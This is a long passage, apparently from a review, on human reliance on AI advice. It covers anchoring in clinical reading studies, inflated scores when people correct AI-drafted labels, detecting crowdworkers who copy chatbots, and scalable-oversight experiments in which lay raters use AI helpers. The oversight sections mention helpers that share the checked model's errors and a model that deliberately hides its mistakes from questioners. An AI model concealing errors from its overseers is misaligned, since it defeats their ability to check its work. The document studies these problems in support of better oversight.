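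Results elsewhere are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with laypeople, run by some of the same researchers. Answering before seeing the AI's answer slightly improved people's predictions in one and made no detectable difference in the other. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did about equally well whether they or the AI answered first. EduPanel's experts, who scored every video before seeing the system's scores, revised fewer than a fifth of their ratings. Asking people to answer first reliably produces a judgment that the AI's answer to that item couldn't have affected, but the evidence that it improves their final judgments is much weaker.

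### How a first answer changes behaviour

Asking raters for a first answer also changes the behavior being measured. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the effort already spent on it and a tendency to look for supporting evidence. They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improved the result. The 5% switch fraction therefore describes radiologists who had already committed to an answer. It doesn't measure how often radiologists who see the AI's answer from the start give up their own first impression, because they never record one.

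Most workplaces show the AI's answer from the start, so a low weight of advice in a judge-advisor experiment could lead a hospital or company to believe that its staff are more independent than they are. Fogliato and colleagues could measure the difference between the two procedures because they assigned some radiologists to answer first and others to see the AI's answer from the start. An experiment in which everyone answers first can't measure this difference because it has no comparison group.

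Asking for a second answer raises another difficulty, because people may do better on a second attempt even without advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 written cases of rare diseases without reference books. The physicians then read the main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and diagnosed the same cases again on the same day. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones.

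No group diagnosed the cases twice without the model, so the rise combines the effect of its advice with whatever the physicians gained from a second look. They could also remember which cases they had found difficult. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call the findings exploratory. Rereading a short description probably doesn't often bring the name of a rare disease to mind, so the advice is the more likely cause of most of the gain. The researchers could have measured its effect by asking half of the physicians to repeat the cases without advice and subtracting their improvement from that of the other half.

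Li and colleagues also report that no physician changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one in 1,680 pairs of answers. This is weak evidence that the physicians resisted bad advice, because few of them could have received it after a correct first answer. The model's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, so at most 80 of the 1,680 pairs could have combined a correct first answer with wrong advice. The true number may be much lower, because most physicians in both groups had already got those four cases wrong by themselves. The relative self-reliance score would be a perfect 1, but it would be based on a small and unrepresentative set of items.

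The same counts suggest considerable under-reliance. The model was right in 36 cases, which gives 1,512 pairs of answers. The physicians' first answers were correct only 808 times across all cases, so at least 704 wrong first answers were followed by correct advice. Only 435 wrong answers became right, so relative AI reliance was at most 62%. In one of the four cases the model got wrong, its list of alternatives included the correct disease, and most senior physicians gave the right answer the second time. Counting that advice as wrong would miss the help it may have given.

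In a mammography study by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's output, which gave a level of suspicion and marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the four-week gap to reduce the influence of memory, but they also showed the residents their own first grades and confidence ratings. This restored much of the first answers' influence, and the researchers say the residents might have changed more grades if they had not seen them.

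The residents changed their grade in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. In another 14.6%, they changed only their confidence, which the switch fraction and the two reliance scores would have missed because they count decisions. Counting only decisions fits the definition of over-reliance that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) takes from Schemmer and colleagues, which treats over-reliance as an action and excludes feelings and attitudes. But confidence can affect what happens next, since a resident who becomes surer of a wrong grade is less likely to ask a colleague to look at the image.

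Residents generally changed their grades in the direction the AI suggested. When it found nothing, they lowered 67 grades and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered three. They changed their grade in 27.0% of readings where their initial confidence was 2 and in 3.6% where it was 5. Sensible updating would produce this pattern, since people should give more weight to advice when their own evidence is weak, but it also means that the AI had the most influence where residents were least able to notice its mistakes.

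Whenever residents made a change, they chose a reason from a short list. For changed grades, 37% said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and 32% said they trusted it over their first judgment. For changes in confidence alone, 83% chose trust, which Cîrlig and colleagues suggest may reflect passive reassurance. That is hard to establish because the only other options were an overlooked finding and "other/unclear", so a resident who felt surer because the AI had reached the same grade had no option that clearly fit.

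Raters can reasonably become more confident when the AI agrees with them. In the worked example, the unassisted rater is right on 86% of the items where the AI agrees and 33% of those where it disagrees, or 70% overall. A rater who knew this and kept every first answer would become much more confident where the AI agreed and much less confident where it disagreed, but their average confidence would stay at 70%. If raters' confidence matches their accuracy, their average confidence can rise only as much as their accuracy does.

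The residents' confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times, and the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 grew from 70.0% to 81.3%. Their accuracy improved much less. They gave the same grade as a panel of two experts in 46.6% of readings before seeing the AI and 47.6% afterwards, and they agreed with the experts on whether a breast was suspicious in 90.9% of readings before and 92.3% after. The residents may have become overconfident, or they may have been too cautious at first. They may also have become surer from looking at the images again, and a second reading without AI could have tested this.

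## Labels made by people who review AI output

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the correct answers before they asked anyone to judge. Organisations that build datasets often don't know them, so they have an AI label the items and ask people to correct its labels, expecting this to be quicker than labelling by hand. They then treat the corrected labels as ground truth, and may use them to score the same AI. Any mistake the reviewers let through is recorded as the correct answer, so the AI gets credit for it if it is scored on those labels.

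### How an AI's errors enter the reference

The AI's score against reviewed labels is the share of its answers that the reviewers kept. If p is the AI's true accuracy, and r and w are again the shares of its right and wrong answers that people accept, then

measured accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w.

The AI in the worked example is right on 80% of items. It scores 95% against the echo's labels. It also scores 80% against the discriminating rater's labels, but only because this rater happened to reject as many right answers as they accepted wrong ones, eight of each. It scores 70% against the unassisted rater's labels, because that rater's mistakes lower its score.

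*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an imperfect reference makes a test look more accurate if the two tend to err on the same patients, and less accurate if their errors are independent. A special case is *incorporation bias*, which arises when the test under study helps to determine the reference. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of testing whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. The surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray will seem to predict surgery better than it does. Reviewing an AI's labels creates a strong form of this bias, because the AI's answer becomes the reference unless a reviewer changes it.

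Incorporation bias can also distort comparisons between tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for sepsis in newborns and found that ten of them included another test in the reference standard, which gave that other test an advantage. If an organisation compares two AIs using labels made by correcting one AI's output, that AI gets the same advantage.

Building several references for the same items and seeing how the scores change is a better way to measure the effect of incorporation bias than comparing published studies. Studies with and without the bias also differ in other ways, and the estimates can be imprecise. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an estimate that the bias multiplies a test's diagnostic odds ratio, a summary of how well it separates sick from healthy people, by 1.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.8, so the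 true effect could be large or absent.

### Correcting a parser's output

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied parsers, programs that mark the grammar of a sentence. For each word, a parser names the word it depends on and the relation between them. In "She reads books", "books" depends on "reads" as its object. Language researchers had long built reference sets by correcting parsers' output, and Berzak and colleagues believed they were the first to demonstrate systematically that this inflates parsers' scores.

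The study used 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by learners of English, and five students who had trained together and spent months on similar work. Each sentence had its own random assignment of students to roles. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and another corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The reviewers didn't know whether a draft came from a person or a program, and they had to mark each word as approved or changed so that they couldn't skip one by accident.

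This produced three reference sets for the same sentences. The table gives the share of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Reference set | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human draft | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers are almost tied on the human-based set, but each scores about four points higher than the other on the set made from its own output. A researcher who had only one of the parser-based sets would conclude that the parser whose output the students had corrected was clearly better.

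The higher scores alone don't show that the parser-based labels are worse, since a parser could have been right where the person who wrote the human draft was wrong. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues therefore asked the fifth student, who had not worked on it, to rank the competing labels without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the human-based label in 62% to 64% of its disagreements with the Turbo-based set and 57% to 61% of those with the RBG-based set. The preference was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. However, the judges had learned the same conventions as the people who wrote the human drafts, which may have made those labels look more natural to them.

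The scores also rose for a reason that may be less harmful. Each parser did better on the set made from the other parser's output than on the human-based set, by about 2.5 points on average, so reviewers must have kept some answers that both parsers gave. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, judges preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had given the answer, judges preferred the human label 52% of the time for parts of speech and for relations, and 58% for dependencies. These nearly even splits suggest that many of the shared answers were as good as the human ones.

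*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found no loss of quality when annotators corrected a parser's output on Czech text instead of labeling it from scratch. Four annotators labeled some passages from scratch and corrected the parser's output on others, with each pair of annotators doing both kinds of work. On the strictest measure, 94.5% of words were right after correction and 94.3% when the annotators worked from scratch, a difference well within chance. Correcting was also faster and gave more consistent labels. The parser was right on about 91% of words in similar text, so it gave annotators fewer mistakes to overlook than the parsers that Berzak and colleagues used on learners' essays.

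These findings are compatible, because two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still produce very different scores for the AI. Suppose a parser is right on 91 words out of 100, and two people each produce labels that are right on 95. One person corrected the parser's output and fixed four of its nine mistakes, so the parser agrees with these labels on 96 words. The other worked from scratch and made five mistakes, all on words the parser got right, so the parser agrees with these labels on only 86. Either set might be good enough to train a new parser, but scoring the old parser against the corrected set would overstate its accuracy by five points.

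### Suggestions on subjective tasks

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task that depends far more on interpretation than grammar, which has detailed rules that reviewers can consult. They took 200 quotes from recorded conversations in New York about COVID-19 and asked crowdworkers which of 20 labels applied to each. The labels covered topics such as reasons for getting vaccinated and help received from community organisations. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The preprint reports 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations across all its experiments, while the published abstract reports 350 annotators.

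A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4. One saw them as a line of text under the quote, another saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted among the options. The researchers measured overlap as the share of GPT-4's labels that each group also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
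|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as though each group's labels were the truth. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the group's with the share of the group's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead. Schroeder and colleagues accept that nobody would recommend testing a model on labels it had influenced, but they worry that people expect human review to solve this problem. In the experiment it did not, even with five reviewers for each quote.

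Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although some of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. Schroeder and colleagues included questions with clear answers to check that annotators understood the task, and annotators failed about 12% of them, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone gave the same answer in an earlier test, so they can help identify annotators who don't read the quotes, but not those who read them and defer to GPT-4 whenever the answer is unclear.

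### Agreement among people who saw the same suggestions

Researchers who have no ground truth often check labels by comparing those given by people working separately. They usually report a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. But two people who have seen the same AI's answers may agree only because both followed the AI, like the followers in Goldman's example who believe whatever their guru says.

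Suppose two echoes each accept a random 95% of the answers in the worked example. They agree with each other on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is 0.81, which researchers usually read as excellent. Two discriminating raters are more accurate, but they agree on only 76% of items and have a kappa of 0.52. Someone who chose between the pairs by kappa would therefore pick the echoes.

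Experiments show the same rise in agreement. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts decided which topics appeared in plans written by school principals. Their average kappa was 0.57 without AI and 0.71 when they saw a language model's suggestions, while their agreement with the model rose from 55% to 73%. Results were similar when analysts were warned not to rely too heavily on the suggestions, with a kappa of 0.69 and 71% agreement with the model.

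Giving each person a different draft makes their agreement more informative. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) labelled the grammar of texts in an Alsatian dialect that had no dedicated tools. For each sentence, they gave the two annotators drafts from different programs, chosen at random. The annotators still reached a kappa of at least 0.90 for parts of speech in every batch. They could not have copied this agreement from a common draft, although the programs may have made some of the same mistakes. Bernhard and colleagues nonetheless suspect that the annotators trusted the part-of-speech drafts too much. After the annotators discussed their differences, the final version departed more from their part-of-speech labels than from their dependency labels, even though the programs had drafted parts of speech better than dependencies.

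### Measuring agreement beyond the AI

Even when everyone has seen the same AI's answers, researchers can measure whether people agree more than those answers explain. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for requesters whose workers may be secretly copying a chatbot. The requester has a language model label the items and groups them by its label. Within each group, the requester then compares how often two workers agree on the same item with how often one worker's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item.

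Within a group, the model gave the same answer to every item. If the workers are only copying the model, they agree equally often whether they are judging the same item or different ones. If they have looked at the items, they agree more often when judging the same one. The table applies this comparison to pairs of raters from the worked example, assuming that their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

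| Pair of raters | Accuracy of each | Kappa | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 70% | 0.20 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Echoes | 77% | 0.81 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 points |
| Discriminating | 84% | 0.52 | 76% | 68% | 8 points |

With two possible answers and raters of equal skill, the last column equals

2p(1 − p)(r − w)².

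The difference in agreement between same-item and different-item comparisons is zero for raters who only echo the AI, so researchers can detect them without knowing any correct answers. But the differences are small, and reliably distinguishing the unassisted pair's two-point difference from zero would take a few thousand items. The method also requires that the raters' mistakes be unrelated once the truth and the AI's answer are fixed. Two people who believe the same misleading web page will also agree more on the same item than on different ones, and the method will count this as information.

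Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels for offensive comments and for people's preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or usually gave the most common label. On the preference data, the method distinguished real from simulated workers with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for simple agreement and 0.70 for a similar method that didn't use the model's labels. On the three sets of offensiveness labels, it beat that similar method by only 0.01 or 0.02. Detecting copying by real workers is harder, since they may copy some answers and think about others.

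The requester also has to guess which chatbot the workers used. Zhang and colleagues found that using a different model's labels often left much of the copying undetected. Even when the requester used the same model, its separate answers to a question remained somewhat correlated. An organisation that openly asks people to review an AI's output can avoid this problem by saving the exact answer each reviewer saw.

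### When there is no single right answer

Many labelling tasks have several defensible answers. When one of the New York speakers says that a community group "has a lot of activities", a reasonable person might or might not count this as a reason to trust the group. The acceptance rates r and w have no meaning without a right answer, but researchers can still compare assisted labels with blind ones in other ways.

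One measure is how often people use each label. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the control group found four quotes in which the speaker based a health decision on data, which made this the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. The group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which tied this motive for second place. A health department relying on the assisted labels might have decided to publish more statistics.

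Researchers can also measure how far the assisted labels are from the consensus of unassisted people. The 40% overlap between GPT-4 and the control group is hard to interpret by itself, because two groups of five unassisted people would also disagree on a task like this. A second control group would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of people. If the two unassisted groups matched each other on 60% of labels, for example, GPT-4's 40% would be only modestly lower, and an assisted group that matched GPT-4 on 85% would agree with it more than the unassisted groups agreed with each other.

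Finally, judges who don't know where the labels came from can say which they prefer, as they did for Berzak and colleagues. Unlike the other two measures, this can show whether assistance made the labels better or worse in the judges' opinion. The judges must not have seen the AI's suggestions, or they may prefer labels that resemble them.

A shift toward the AI's labels isn't necessarily an error, because people with 20 labels to consider for every quote may overlook some that they would accept if somebody pointed them out. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what a sentence reveals about its speaker, annotators rarely applied a wrong label but often missed a right one. When an expert rechecked a set of disputed items, the original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine categories, but their recall was often around 0.5. For example, the language model had applied the "vegetarian"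 label to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", and the annotators had missed it. They probably missed fewer labels overall, since the expert rechecked only items chosen for disagreements.

The rise from four quotes to 19 could therefore include real cases that the control group missed. It could also come from GPT-4 using a broader definition of data, a possibility Schroeder and colleagues raise for labels on which the model and the control group rarely matched. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the control group, which suggests that the two models interpret some labels similarly to each other and differently from people.

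Whether the shift is a problem depends on the purpose of the labels. If a researcher wants to know how people in a community interpret a remark, they are trying to measure the blind answers, and any shift toward the model's answers makes the measurement worse. If the researcher wants to find every quote that mentions a vaccine clinic, the model's suggestions may improve the result.

### Blind samples

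The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample without seeing the AI's output, then score the AI against their labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking a language model's errors separately for each category before using its labels, and checking how these errors affect the conclusions. An average score could easily hide errors on a rare label such as the one about data.

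To estimate within about ten percentage points what share of the AI's mistakes reviewers let through, a researcher needs a sample with around 100 AI mistakes. This takes some 500 blind labels if the AI is wrong on 20% of items, and 2,000 if it is wrong on 5%. The blind labels also need to be accurate. In the worked example, a single unassisted rater would put the AI's accuracy at 70% instead of 80%. A majority vote of five such raters would put it at 82%, if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, but would cost five times as much.

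Working blind can also make people less consistent. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes research on *criteria drift*, in which people change their standards as they see more examples. It argues that giving a long answer a single score is so demanding that people interpret the same instructions differently, overlook things and lose interest.

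*WhoSaidIt* reduces the harm from missed labels by showing people the model's output after they have recorded their own labels. An expert then reviews a set of items chosen because of disagreements. This keeps a blind label for every item, but it saves no labelling time, and the expert will not find mistakes that people and the model share.

Berzak and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes less work, in which people review the answers that several parsers agree on and label the rest from scratch. Their two parsers gave the same dependency and relation for 87% of words, so people would label only about 13% from scratch. They didn't test the procedure, and it depends on the parsers being right when they agree. That seems less safe to assume for subjective labels, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other much more than with people.

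### People write the criteria and the AI applies them

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presents a tool for comparing AI systems that write long answers to questions. An expert decides what a good answer should contain, and a language model checks which answers contain it. The expert lists *nuggets*, which are single pieces of information, and marks each as essential, desirable or something to avoid.

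The expert first reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights passages or writes notes. In Dietz's example, an expert reading about the avocado trade notes that the fruit's popularity has led to a rise in crime. The language model turns this note into a question to check other answers against, and the expert can edit the wording. The expert then sees which answers the model marked as addressing the question, with quotations, and can make the nugget broader or narrower before adding it to the list. At the end, the expert checks whether the ranking of the systems matches their own impression of the answers.

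The expert therefore never has to accept or reject a score the model has given. The list also shows what the score depends on, so another person can dispute a particular nugget. Dietz acknowledges that language models can write nuggets on their own, but argues that this would weaken the protection against circular evaluation.

Some AI influence remains. The expert gets ideas from the answers under evaluation, so a fact that every system leaves out may never become a nugget. The model also drafts the final wording, which can change what the expert meant. Most importantly, the model decides whether each answer contains a nugget, and it may be more likely to find nuggets in answers written in a style like its own. The expert only reviews these decisions, which is the arrangement that Dietz wants to avoid. The final check can also hide these problems if the expert adjusts the weights until the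 ranking matches their impression.

Dietz presents a prototype and reports no trial with users. Researchers could test the AI's part by having people match a random sample of nuggets and answers without seeing the model's decisions, then checking whether the model's mistakes favour particular systems. To test the expert's part, they could ask some experts to write nuggets before reading any answers and others afterwards, and see whether the two sets of nuggets produce different rankings of the systems.

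## Experiments on people who use AI to supervise AI

Reviewing an AI's labels is one case of the broader problem of how people can check the output of an AI that may know more than they do. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, or *amplified oversight* at Google DeepMind. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so if a false answer convinces a rater, the model can learn to give more answers like it. In much of the research on this problem, the rater has an AI helper, often the model under review or a closely related one.

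To score such an experiment, researchers need questions that they can answer but the participants can't. They usually recruit lay people, give them specialised questions, and have experts settle the correct answers. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants stand in for experts who might one day have to supervise a model more capable than they are.

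### Errors that the helper shares

A rater in this setting sees two AI outputs, the answer under review and the helper's opinion of it. If the rater always accepts the helper's opinion, the rater adds nothing to the check, and it is useful only to the extent that the helper and the model under review make different mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One helper approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That is 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers it approves are right. A second helper learned from the same text as the model and picked up many of the same falsehoods. It also approves 90% of the right answers, but it approves 75% of the wrong ones, or 15 of the 20. Only 83% of the answers it approves are right, compared with 80% before any checking. A rater who follows the second helper accepts 15 mistakes that each appear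 to be supported by two separate sources.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was also related to the system it checked. The sentences came from Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained further. It searched the web and learned from demonstrations written by people, both of which should have made it less likely to repeat Gemini's mistakes. The accuracy figures don't show whether they had that effect, because they combine approvals of false sentences with rejections of true ones. Researchers could test for shared errors by comparing how often a helper approves false statements from its own model family and from unrelated models.

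People may add little even when the AI assisting them has useful knowledge of its own. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Ten ways to show a fact-check

In their own study, Jain and colleagues had three raters trained in fact-checking label each sentence, and used the majority label as the ground truth. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common rating among the rest. Its confidence score was the share of those outputs that gave this rating, and the score matched the fact-checker's accuracy fairly well.

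The fact-checker's score was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. Using the human votes for these sentences and the fact-checker's ratings for all the others raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues call this *hybridisation*. They chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

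The fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them, nearly half, were among the 280 sentences (15% of the total) that hybridisation sent to people. Nobody reviewed the other 125 or so, because the fact-checker was more confident about those sentences.

The researchers next tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten experiments with separate groups, averaging 72 raters each. One group had no assistance. Another saw the fact-checker's search results, and a third also saw the quotations the fact-checker had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations that included its reasoning, ratings or confidence score. The last group saw a one-turn debate, made up of one output with arguments that the sentence was accurate and another with arguments that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned all the assisted raters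 that the information could be misleading.

Only the group that saw the search results and evidence was significantly more accurate than unassisted raters on the 280 sentences (73.3% compared with 67.3%). The fuller displays didn't help, and splitting the results by whether the fact-checker's rating was right shows why.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
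|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy of 60.5%. Raters who saw the reasoning and ratings were about 15 points more accurate than unassisted raters where the fact-checker was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. They matched its rating on 86% of the sentences it got right and up to 55% of those it got wrong, a difference of about 31 points, compared with 33 points for unassisted raters. The full display therefore made people agree with the fact-checker more often without making them better at telling its right ratings from its wrong ones. Showing only the evidence increased the difference to 43 points. The confidence score can't explain much of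 these gaps, because it was between 0.5 and 0.62 for all 280 sentences.

Raters also over-relied significantly on the fact-checker when they saw its overall rating with a confidence score but no reasoning. The rating by itself lowered accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, but not significantly. The debate didn't help raters whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, and the group that saw it had the lowest overall accuracy of the ten groups, at 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate, which had twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides.

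The good results with evidence alone don't show that people can resist a mistaken AI, because Jain and colleagues count the fact-checker as wrong whenever its final rating is wrong, even if its evidence is sound. To test whether people can resist misleading evidence, researchers would have to judge the evidence for each sentence separately from the rating.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In an additional experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of answers right. Unassisted raters with this incentive did better on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the incentive), which suggests that they tried harder on difficult items. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and ratings still did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted raters with the same incentive.

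### What changed when the raters had practice

Jain and colleagues then opened the evidence experiment to everyone who had taken part before, to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Combining these votes with the fact-checker's ratings gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, two percentage points more than combining them with unassisted votes. Practice could account for part of the improvement, because the unassisted votes came from the first round and many of the raters in this experiment had already had practice.

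A third wave of experiments supports this explanation. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the full output with ratings and confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Hybridisation reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with votes from raters who saw the evidence.

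An assistant can therefore help beginners and harm the same people once they have improved. A company that tested one on new staff would need to repeat the test later. But the third wave doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who got it. The raters who returned may already have been more capable or more interested in the task. They had also done fact-checking for other teams, and they could join more than one of the experiments. Some people in the unassisted group may therefore have learned from the assistant earlier, which would make their improvement partly a lasting benefit of assistance.

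### Questioning a model about its own answer

In the fact-checking study, people saw a fixed display. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues instead let lay people hold open-ended conversations with an unreliable language model before answering difficult questions. The participants did better than either people or the model alone. They reported asking for specific facts and cross-examining the model, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies helped.

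Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

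This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and guesses the rest with 25% accuracy, scoring 47.5% overall. A model is right on 65% of the questions, regardless of which ones the person knows. If the person answers the 30 and defers to the model on the other 70, their accuracy is 75.5%. The person corrects none of the model's mistakes on those 70. All the gain over the model comes from the 30 questions the person could already answer, so the person would add nothing to a later model that also knew those answers.

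The reanalysis makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be associated with more mistakes even if the conversations helped. The pattern also didn't appear on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, which participants had five minutes to answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants couldn't read a whole story in that time, so they couldn't answer from their own knowledge. The gain on QuALITY therefore needs another explanation.

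Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that participants would rarely know the answers to. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final estimate. The instructions taught them the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful and told them not to search the web. Half the participants also read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

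Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting GPT-3.5 and 71% of the time afterwards. GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, so participants would have done better by always accepting those answers.

Of the participants' 768 answers, 192 were to questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong when asked directly. Participants got 72 of these right, but their overall accuracy implies that they got about 103 of the other 576 wrong. They gave GPT-3.5's answer on about 82% of the questions it got right and up to 62% of those it got wrong, so their verdicts added some information even though they were less accurate than GPT-3.5.

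Not all of that information came from the participants. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended in a right answer despite GPT-3.5's original mistake. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught it in a contradiction, pieced together the answer from different questions, or both. The other 12 included four in which the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they intended. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it depends on the model contradicting itself. A model that is consistently wrong, or that deliberately hides a mistake, would give these participants much less evidence of the mistake.

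Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. This difference wasn't significant, but in an exploratory analysis, those who saw both arguments did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. They also moved less toward its answers in general. Like the debate in Jain and colleagues' study, seeing both arguments seems to have reduced the AI's influence without significantly improving overall accuracy.

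### Researching a model's answer

People might do better with more time and access to other sources. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using chatbots, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was correct most of the time, but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

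Half the participants also saw six questions, written by GPT-4, that they might research to check its answer. GPT-4 was advising people on how to find its own errors, so its advice could share the mistakes in its answers. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a lay person toward the right answer, compared with 55% of those it had marked as high priority.

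Participants with these suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 people, the suggestions significantly lowered accuracy (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, who received $15 for each correct answer and slightly different instructions. Participants in both groups could have scored 75% by copying GPT-4's answers, without doing about 16 hours of research.

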